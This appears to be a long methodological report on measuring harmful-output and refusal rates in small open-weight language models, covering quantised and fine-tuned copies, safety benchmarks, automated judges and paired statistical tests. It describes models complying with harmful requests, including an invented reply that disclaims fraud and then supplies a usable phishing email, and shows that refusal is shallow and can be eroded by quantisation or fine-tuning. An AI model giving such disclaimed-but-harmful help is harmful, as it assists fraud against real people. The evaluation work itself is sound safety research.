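# How model size, quantisation and fine-tuning change measured harmfulness in small open-weight language models

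## Small open-weight models, their copies, and what "harmfulness" measures

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A small model has up to about 10 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card, so testing its safety takes little hardware. An evaluator sends the model a few hundred harmful requests and counts how often it helps.

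Suppose a report finds that one 3-billion-parameter model, run as a compressed 4-bit copy, gave harmful answers to 20% of 400 test requests. The testers ran only that copy, so the result is too narrow to support the claim that "small open models answer one harmful request in five." The figure may not hold even for the developer's original release, which was at 16-bit precision. The claim would also cover the 1-billion and 8-billion versions the developer probably offers, models that other people have trained further on their own data, and next year's model of the same name, which will be trained differently.

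### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in this calculation that are set during training.

Most of a model's training happens in pretraining, where the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce five more. It has also absorbed much of the dangerous knowledge in that text. Instruction tuning then uses examples of requests and good answers to train the model to respond to requests. Refusal training adds examples in which the good answer to a harmful request is to decline. Developers often mix these two stages. The *original* is the instruction-tuned model as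 the developer released it, at full 16-bit precision.

Refusal training mostly changes what a model tends to say and leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place. The change can also be shallow. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, draws on earlier research which found that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a reply. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so changing those weights for an unrelated reason may also change refusal.

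### One release, many files

A developer usually starts with models of several sizes, each with its own weights. Models of different sizes or generations that share a name make up a *family*. People then copy the weights and constantly alter them.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Three billion weights take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. Fine-tuning trains the released model further on new data. Many people do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Any modified copy is a *variant* of the original. A *build* is one specific file of weights, made with one tool and one set of options. Two 4-bit builds of the same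 model can therefore contain different numbers throughout.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these lines of descent through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. One example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies came directly from IBM's file. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. The other 128 descendants (88%) all came from those two, so a test of IBM's file is weak evidence about them unless refusal survives that first fine-tuning. The real tree may be larger, since the mapping relies on the parent that each uploader declares, and about a third of the models on the site had no documentation page.

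Most of the people who make these copies have no connection with the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen's own account. The ten most downloaded models of that year included a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B and one of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

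The gap between the number of copies published by developers and by others is even wider for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. The article summarises a Hugging Face report, so these figures are second-hand, but its total for Qwen derivatives matches the one Constellation Research quotes directly from the report.

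That total was 151,448 Qwen-based repositories in August 2026, compared with 82,506 based on Google's models. From January through July, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. According to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, Hugging Face in March counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base and over 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. All these figures cover models of every size.

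The share of public models that are quantised is harder to estimate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2.67 million public repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 and kept 66,909 for study, dropping the newest, those under 300 MiB and those with fewer than two likes. Quantised versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked 80%, or about 29% of the two groups combined. These figures include image and speech models. The researchers identified quantised versions by names and tags such as "gguf" and "4bit", so they missed unlabelled copies. The filter on likes alone removed some 900,000 repositories, and because quantised copies are more common among the less-liked models, the share across the whole site may well be higher.

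*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned LoRA adapters, and that Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had more than any other base model.

Download counts are a poor guide to which small models people run in late 2026, because they record requests for files, and one automated process can generate thousands of them. The AI Wire gives models under 1 billion parameters 83% of all-time downloads, but its leading example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for search and does not answer questions. According to traeai's summary, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), Hugging Face's summer post on open models ranks Qwen first and Gemma second for use on people's own machines. This ranking and the derivative counts make the small Qwen and Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B reasonable choices for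 an evaluator who wants a widely used model.

Recent safety studies use much the same models. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that an evaluation holds only for the artefact tested. His models included Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Granite-3.3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Several of the models in these studies date from 2024, but Qwen's Hugging Face page already lists a Qwen4 collection, whose first entries include an 8-bit build of a 35-billion-parameter model.

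### What the rates count

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The *harmful-output rate*, also called the attack success rate or fulfilment rate, is the share of harmful requests for which the model supplies the harmful content requested. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request, and measuring it requires a separate set of harmless prompts. For all three measures, a *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each reply.

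The first two rates need not add up to 100%. Take a request for an email that tricks a bank customer into giving away a password, and three invented replies to it:

| Reply | Refusal? | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No |
| "I can't encourage fraud. For awareness only, here is a sample you could adapt:" and then a usable email | No | Yes |
| "The bank the password is please of the email the bank is" | No | No |

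A crude judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't" mistakes the second reply for a refusal, and one that counts every non-refusal as harmful misclassifies the third. Real models produce both kinds of reply. In one of Kaya's test conditions, many replies from a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B opened with something like a refusal and then began to comply. Kaya's judge therefore used four labels (complying, partly complying, not complying, incoherent), and only the first two counted as harmful.

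The choice can substantially change the headline number for the same set of replies. Suppose that in the opening case the model plainly refused 300 of the 400 requests, gave harmful content for 80 and produced gibberish for 20. The refusal rate is 75% and the harmful-output rate is 20%, but counting every non-refusal as harmful gives 25%. If 30 of the 80 harmful replies open with a disclaimer, a phrase-matching judge would count those as refusals too, for a total of 330, and the 25% would fall to 17.5%.

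A correct label of "fulfilled" doesn't show how harmful a reply is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave one hate-speech prompt to fine-tuned versions of a Llama and a Mistral model. The judge marked both replies as fulfilling the request, although the Llama reply was essentially harmless and the Mistral reply was highly toxic. The team then scored both models' fulfilled hate-speech replies with Perspective API, Google's tool for estimating how toxic a reader would find a text. Average toxicity rose with fine-tuning in the Mistral model. It changed much less in the Llama model, even though that model fulfilled more of the full set of harmful requests as fine-tuning went on.

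### Willingness and ability

A reply does harm only if the model tries to help and is good enough for the help to be worth something. Write *w* for the share of harmful requests that the model attempts, and *a* for the share of those attempts that yield something usable. The rate of usable harmful output is then

*h* = *w* × *a*

and very different models can share the same *h*. One attempts 25% of requests and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, which gives 20%. Another attempts 80% and succeeds in 25% of them, which gives 20% again. Now let a later version of each raise its success rate to 90% with willingness unchanged. The first goes to 22.5% and the second to 72%. For anyone trying to guess next year's result from this year's, the split matters more than the product.

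Most published figures do not separate the two, and it is often unclear which one they are closer to. A judge that checks whether a reply resembles what was requested can detect a numbered list of laboratory steps, but it usually cannot determine whether the steps would work. A harmful-output rate from such a judge lies somewhere between *w* and *h*, and the gap between them could be large for a small model with patchy knowledge. The gap also varies by topic, since a 1-billion-parameter model can write a usable insult but working malicious code is much harder for it to write.

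Evaluators can estimate a model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse. They can ask it harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same field, which there is no reason to refuse. They can also test a copy that no longer refuses and have specialists grade its output. Neither method measures how much more a person gains from the model than from an ordinary web search, which is quite possibly the deciding question for small models.

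### The main prompt sets

The requests themselves usually come from a public collection, and a score of 20% means something different on each.

SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Fraser and colleagues group the categories into hate speech, help with crimes and torts, potentially inappropriate topics such as fake news, and potentially unqualified advice in areas such as medicine, law and finance. A reply counts as fulfilment if it "provides substantial content that directly assists with the given unsafe instruction". Every category carries the same weight, so a model that fulfils every request in nine categories and refuses all the others scores 90 out of 440, or 20.5%, whether those nine concern financial advice or terrorism. This makes the total hard to interpret without a breakdown by category.

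AdvBench, from 2023, is older and cruder. Its main part is a list of about 500 one-line instructions to do or explain something harmful, many of them nearly identical. A second part contains harmful strings used to test whether an attack can make a model produce an exact output. The list of instructions has been public for years, so a low score may partly reflect training on them or on similar prompts.

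HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 text-only items: 200 plain requests, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics or pages of a book. A reply to a copyright item counts as harmful only if it reproduces the actual text, so a small model that tries to comply but gets the text wrong is scored as harmless. The score on this quarter of the set therefore depends heavily on how much the model has memorised, and including or excluding these items changes how small models compare with large ones.

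XSTest measures the opposite failure, over-refusal, in which a model declines safe requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Kaya uses the 250 safe prompts and adds 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. A model that declined every request would score 0% harmful output on SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and HarmBench, and only its 100% over-refusal on prompts like these would reveal the problem.

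## Measuring one build and comparing it with another

Most of the work in a sound evaluation comes before any statistics. An evaluator records the setup, chooses the prompts, checks the judge against human labels, and repeats the run to measure how much the result varies when nothing has changed. To compare a second build with the first, the evaluator runs it on the same prompts under the same settings and sets the two lists of labels side by side.

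### Recording the setup

The name "Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit" fits many different files. A hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, identifies one of them, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Kaya published hashes for all three originals. A link is less reliable because the owner of a repository can replace a file and keep its name. Without a hash or at least a revision number, nobody can be sure of repeating the test on the same file, and two evaluators who disagree may have run different files.

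The file is only part of the record:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| File hash and repository revision | The file behind the name may have changed |
| Conversion tool, version and options | Another 4-bit build of the same model has different weights |
| Runtime (the program that runs the model), hardware and batch size | Rounding differs, and some replies differ with it |
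| Chat template and any date in it | The model receives different text |
| System prompt | Standing instructions can raise or lower refusal |
| Reasoning on or off | One setting can hide a change that the other reveals |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seeds | Nobody can tell random variation from a real difference |
| Reply-length cap | The harmful part of a reply may fall after the cut |

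A chat template is the markers and text that a program puts around a user's message before the model receives it. Llama's template inserts the current date, so the prompt changes from day to day unless the evaluator fixes the date. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt, so a record that reads "system prompt: none" can be wrong. If the original and the variant run with different templates, the measured shift combines the effects of the template and the weights, and no later analysis can separate them.

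For models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, testing only with reasoning on can miss a change in behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the default setting, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, the same models' behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

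Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. Benchmark papers have no standard value, and Fraser and colleagues point out that they have used 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. The sensible choice is the setting that users of the build will have, which is often the runtime's default.

The length cap can affect the judge's verdict, because a reply that opens like a refusal may be cut off before it begins to comply. Kaya's judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of the replies that hit the 128-token cap and on 12.9% of those that ended before it.

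### Choosing the prompts

An evaluation needs several hundred harmful prompts and a separate set of harmless ones to measure over-refusal. The evaluator should fix both lists before seeing any results, because if they try five prompt sets and report the one with the largest shift, the size of that shift is partly due to chance.

The number of prompts determines the precision. Much of the current advice on this goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that the test could have used. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over that whole population, is then

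standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

for a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts. With a harmful-output rate of 20% on 400 prompts, this gives 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 16% to 24%. With 100 prompts it would run from 12% to 28%.

The formula holds only when the prompts are independent, and in harmful-prompt collections they often aren't. Ten rewordings of one request give an evaluator much less information than ten different requests, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for related questions giving similar results. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary standard error. Suppose the 400 safety prompts are 40 requests with ten wordings each, and labels for the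 same request correlate at 0.3. The interval around 20% then widens from about ±4 points to about ±7.5. An evaluator can also thin out the duplicates beforehand, or write paraphrases deliberately and count each underlying question once, as Kaplan does.

### Checking the judge

Switching judges can change the measured harmfulness rate by more than switching between most builds does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 replies from two small models as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, but if partial and full compliance both count as harmful, the harmful-output rate is 13.0% by Llama's labels and 19.6% by Claude's. Larsen had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which rate is more accurate.

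To check a judge's labels, a person has to label a random sample of the replies without seeing those labels or knowing which build wrote each reply. The sample must include replies that the judge called harmless, since some of them may be harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them, on average, only slightly better than chance. That is worrying for anyone testing adversarial prompts, but the replies were an unusually hard selection. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, some of them from attacks that make thousands of attempts per request, and counted just 1,437 as harmful. These labels can show how often the first judge's flags were wrong, but not how many harmful replies it missed.

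Two numbers describe the errors of a judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. The rate that the judge reports combines its correct detections with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

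true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It carries the name of Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Suppose that the judge flags 20% of 400 replies, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimate is

(0.20 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.57 ≈ 0.30

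or about 30%. In counts, some 119 replies are truly harmful. The judge finds 72 of them and misses 47, and it wrongly flags 8 of the 281 harmless replies, which makes the 80 that it reported. An evaluator who skips this check publishes 20% when the best estimate is half as large again.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. If the sensitivity of 0.60 and the specificity of 0.97 each come from 100 human-labelled replies, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 20% to 39% for the true rate. The raw rate's interval of 16% to 24% is narrower only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors.

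The correction is unreliable when it rests on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of made-up titles in film and product recommendations, estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates fell below zero. Corrected rates can also be negative when a model refuses almost everything. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 flags 3% of harmless replies, so any observed rate under 3% yields a negative estimate. In that range it is better to have people read every flagged reply.

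If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both builds, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the constant part of the error. The observed shift is then the true shift multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is 0.57 in the example, so a true shift of 10 points would appear as 5.7. Kaplan's argument in the drift study that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison, as long as they stay the same, therefore holds for the direction of the shift but not for its size.

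If the judge's error rates differ between builds, the measured rate of harmful output can shift even when the true rate does not. Suppose the true rate is 30% in both builds, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless outputs from each. The original adds disclaimers to its harmful replies, and the judge catches 60% of those replies, so the observed rate is 20.1%. The variant leaves out the disclaimers, and the judge catches 75%, so the observed rate is 24.6%. The evaluator therefore reports a shift of 4.5 points.

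This is a realistic danger because fine-tuning in particular can change a model's style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures how the error rates of four open safety judges change when only the style of the output changes. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can differ between two answering models, although it uses exam questions, not harmful requests. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. With such a difference, estimating the judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to both can be worse than making no correction. In one of the two subjects Fiedler examined, this produced a confidently negative difference between the models when the true difference was positive.

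The evaluator therefore needs human labels from both builds. When labelling time is short, most of it should go to prompts where the judge labelled the two builds' replies differently. The rest should go to a random sample of the other prompts, to catch harm that the judge missed in both builds.

### Repeating the run

Larsen's main experiment measured how often a model with fixed weights changes its decision. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt under 20 configurations, which combined four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 replies. The share of prompts whose replies did not all get the same label ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 to 28% for Qwen 3.

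The abstract of Larsen's first version, from December 2025, described these as prompts that a model refuses in some configurations and complies with in others. That overstates the finding, because a move between refusal and partial compliance also counted. The revised text gives a four-model average that drops from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

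Each prompt also had 20 replies, and one differing reply was enough to count the prompt as changed. The harmful-output rate of a whole run varies much less, because prompts that switch towards harm largely offset those that switch away from it. Stability also differed greatly by type of request. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. A prompt set with many copyright items will therefore look unstable for a reason that has little to do with dangerous content.

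At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across the five seeds, depending on the model, and this rose to between 13% and 24% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, likewise found that individual decisions became much less stable at high temperature even where the average rate changed little.

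Replies can change between runs even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), where the seed has no role. Computers round the result of every addition, so a long sum comes out slightly different when the order of its terms changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the order depends on the graphics card, the software version and how many requests the program processes together. The difference usually doesn't affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of card type, card count and batch size and finds that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same output across them. Storing the numbers at 32-bit precision removes most of the variation. When Larsen processed 32 requests at a time, all five greedy replies were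 identical for 73% of prompts with Llama but only 18% with Qwen 2.5.

The judge, Claude, also added some noise. It gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose five greedy replies were identical. It ran at its default temperature of 1, and an evaluator can avoid most of this noise by running the judge greedily.

On one machine, with one request at a time and unchanged software, greedy decoding normally removes run-to-run variation, but a small change in the weights can still reverse the result. Suppose a model begins its reply to a request with "I" (as in "I can't help") with a probability of 50.1%, and with "Sure" with a probability of 49.9%. Greedy decoding picks "I" every time, and the model always refuses. If quantisation then shifts the two probabilities to 49.9% and 50.1%, every reply begins with "Sure". Because the model builds each token on those before it, the rest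 of the reply follows that opening, and the two builds get opposite labels. With sampling, both would refuse about half the time, and the evaluator would correctly see that almost nothing had changed.

For this reason Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lowering it can also change the average rate of harmful replies. To adapt one of his examples to harmful output, suppose the chance of a harmful reply is spread evenly between zero and two thirds across prompts. Sampling gives a rate of 33%. If a single token decides each reply, greedy decoding produces a harmful reply for exactly those prompts where the chance is above one half, so the rate falls to 25%.

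A better way to reduce noise is to collect several replies per prompt and average them. Some of the noise in a measured rate comes from the choice of prompts and shrinks only when the evaluator adds more prompts. The rest comes from randomness in the replies and shrinks in proportion to the number of replies per prompt. With five replies to each of 400 prompts, the evaluator should average the replies to each prompt and then calculate the standard error across the 400 averages. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

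How much averaging helps depends on which source of noise is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in the answers is usually the larger source. For a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference Wang could detect fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 once the analysis compared the models question by question and averaged repeated answers. It is less certain that refusal tests behave the same way, because a model refuses many prompts every time and those prompts add no random noise. Larsen advises one reply per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperature and at least five at higher temperatures. This advice is based on how well a few replies predict the majority label for a prompt, which is a slightly different goal from estimating the overall rate.

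Without repeat runs, an evaluator can't tell a real change from random variation. When Fraser and colleagues ran the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts five times through the same model, the results varied enough to alter what a researcher might conclude. An evaluator can measure this variation with a null test, which runs the original build twice and treats the second run as if it were a variant. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a null test of answer quality on 220 prompts, in which the difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

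### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose that the original gives harmful output on 60 of 400 prompts and a 4-bit variant on 80. The totals alone leave out which prompts changed:

| | Variant harmful | Variant not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmful | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Original not harmful | 35 | 305 | 340 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

Thirty-five prompts are newly harmful and 15 are newly safe. The *shift*, the change in the rate, is (35 − 15) / 400, or +5 percentage points. The *churn*, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is (35 + 15) / 400, or 12.5%.

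An unpaired test treats the two runs as if they used two separate sets of 400 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.7 points, and *p* is about 0.06. Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two builds had the same true rate. Many evaluators would report "no significant difference" and do no further analysis.

But both builds answered the same prompts, so variation in how easy the prompts are to refuse affects both alike and should not count as uncertainty about the difference between the builds. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose label changed. If the two builds had the same underlying rate, each of the 50 changed prompts would be equally likely to move in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 35 or more heads in 50 tosses is 0.0033. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction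 gives an exact *p* of about 0.007. Analysed this way, the same data give fairly strong evidence of a shift.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this test for comparing a compressed or accelerated model with its original. They use a one-sided version because they look only for a loss of accuracy. Refusal rates can rise or fall after quantisation, so the two-sided version suits a safety comparison better.

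The test gives no indication of how large the shift might be. For that, the evaluator needs the paired standard error:

standard error = √((churn − shift²) / *n*) = √((0.125 − 0.0025) / 400) = 0.0175

or 1.75 points, about two thirds of the unpaired figure. The 95% interval runs from +1.6 to +8.4 points. The variant is very probably more harmful on prompts like these, but the increase could be minor or could be more than half of the original 15%. When each prompt has several replies per build, the same logic applies to the difference between the two averages for each prompt, and Miller gives the formula.

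Churn counts every label that flips, while shift is the net change in the harmful rate, and evaluators often confuse the two. If 25 prompts had become harmful and 25 safe, churn would still be 12.5% but the shift would be zero. The headline "quantisation changed the safety behaviour on one prompt in eight" would be true in both cases. Kübler and colleagues note that labels also flip after changes that leave the model mathematically identical, such as a different order of additions. High churn is therefore weak evidence that a variant is worse. Churn is mainly useful for planning, because the higher it is, the more prompts an evaluator needs to detect a given shift.

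The 305 prompts on which neither build gave harmful output don't affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out items that are unlikely to flip, which saves time without weakening the test. But this changes the rates. Without 200 of the 305 prompts, the same replies would give 30% for the original, 40% for the variant and a shift of 10 points. Anyone who trims a prompt set this way should report the number of prompts whose result changed between builds, and should not compare the resulting rates with those from the full set.

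### Showing that two builds are equivalent

A *p* above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no shift, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To support a claim of "no meaningful difference", an evaluator sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would not matter in practice, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely inside it. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for each end of the margin.

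With a margin of 5 points in either direction, 400 prompts and 50 changed labels, the outcome depends on how the changes divide:

| Newly harmful | Newly safe | Shift | Exact *p* | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | +5.0 | 0.007 | +2.1 to +7.9 | There is a shift, but its size relative to the margin is unclear |
| 30 | 20 | +2.5 | 0.20 | −0.4 to +5.4 | Undecided |
| 26 | 24 | +0.5 | 0.89 | −2.4 to +3.4 | Equivalent within 5 points |

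The 30–20 split is the one evaluators are most likely to misreport, because the difference is not significant but an increase of more than 5 points remains possible. With only 100 prompts and the same churn, the 90% interval extends almost 6 points each way, so the evaluator could not establish equivalence even if the observed shift were zero. If there is truly no shift, the evaluator needs about 430 prompts for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. In a very large test, a shift can be statistically significant and still be well inside the margin.

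The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the data, by judging how much additional harm is acceptable. A margin of five percentage points on 400 prompts corresponds to 20 more harmful replies. That might be tolerable for rude jokes but not for weapons, in which case the dangerous categories need their own, tighter margin and many more prompts.

### Testing several builds

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who compares seven variants with one original at the 5% level has roughly a 30% chance of finding at least one "significant" shift even if none of the variants differs from the original. Testing every pair among the eight builds takes 28 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the problem of multiple comparisons by using a single statistical model for all of them. Looking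 for shifts in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Holm's correction is a simple remedy. The evaluator sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is, the evaluator checks the next value against 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until a value fails. That value and all larger ones count as not significant. The exact *p* of 0.0066 from the worked example would just pass as the smallest of seven (threshold 0.0071) but fail as the smallest of ten (threshold 0.005). A report therefore has to give the number of comparisons made, including those that found no significant difference. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles paired comparisons, clustered prompts and corrections of this kind.

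A final safeguard is a control build that should behave like the original. For a 4-bit variant, the natural choice is an 8-bit build made with the same tool. It rounds the weights much more finely and predicts text almost exactly as the original does, but it goes through the same conversion, generation and judging. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed between 3% and 10% of labels in one test without a significant change in any rate. If the control in the worked example has 22 newly harmful prompts and 18 newly safe ones, its churn is 10% and its shift is +1 point. The 4-bit build's churn of 12.5% is then only slightly higher than the control's, and only its shift is clearly larger.

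A large shift in the control usually points to a fault in the procedure, such as a different chat template or a damaged file. Kaplan used a control for the same purpose in the study of answer quality. It was a faster way of running the model that, mathematically, should not change the distribution of its output, and it exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. An 8-bit build has no such guarantee, so it may cause a small real shift.

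Even in a study with a good control, a significant shift at 4 bits and a non-significant one at 8 bits do not prove that the two builds differ from each other, because the 8-bit result may have narrowly missed the threshold. To claim that 4-bit rounding had an effect that 8-bit rounding did not, the evaluator has to compare the two builds directly by running McNemar's test on the prompts where their labels differ.

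## Does model size change the result?

Model size often changes the harmful-output rate. The rate falls as models get larger in some families, rises in others, and hardly changes in several. Some of this difference between families is probably real, but some comes from the comparisons, because two sizes of one family differ in more than their number of parameters.

### A fair test of size

To test the effect of size, an evaluator runs every size that the developer released in one generation of a model family, using the original 16-bit models. Quantising only the largest model to fit it on the same graphics card would mix the effects of size and quantisation, and quantisation tends to damage small models more. All sizes get the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and length cap.

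"Size" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so it could count as large or small. Comparing models within a dense family avoids this ambiguity because dense models use all their weights for every token.

Because the harmful-output rate is not enough by itself, the evaluator also measures over-refusal at each model size and has people grade the harmful replies, which can be useless when they come from a weak model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model that answered a request for guidance on hurting people by repeating generic phrases such as "Use a sharp object". Automatic fluency scores can miss this problem, because repeated text is easy to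 predict and so counts as fluent.

Testing thousands of prompts gives a precise rate for each model, but it doesn't make up for having only three or four sizes to compare. If size had no effect and the developer's other choices set each rate, the rates of four models would still consistently rise or fall with size in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or one time in twelve. With three models, this would happen one time in three. A general claim about size therefore needs results from several model families.

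Testing only two sizes is even riskier. In Wang and colleagues' results, Qwen1.5 gave harmful output on 11% of plain requests at 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters), 53% at 1.8B and 11% at 4B. An evaluator who tested only the two smaller models would conclude that size makes Qwen1.5 much more harmful, and one who tested only the two larger models would conclude the opposite.

### What else changes with size

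When a small model and a large model come from different developers, differences in their harmfulness mostly reflect the developer rather than the size. Qwen2-1.5B and StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat are almost the same size, but on the same 70 plain requests, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful output 10% of the time and StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat 76%.

Models of different sizes within one family also differ in their training. A developer may train them on different amounts of text, or produce the small ones by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's output. Across the 59 small models that Wang and colleagues tested, those trained on more text tended to give less harmful output on plain requests (rank correlation −0.49). If a developer trains its larger models on more text, an evaluator can mistake the effect of the text for an effect of size. A developer may also adjust safety tuning for each size,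 and the same tuning examples may affect a small model differently from a large one.

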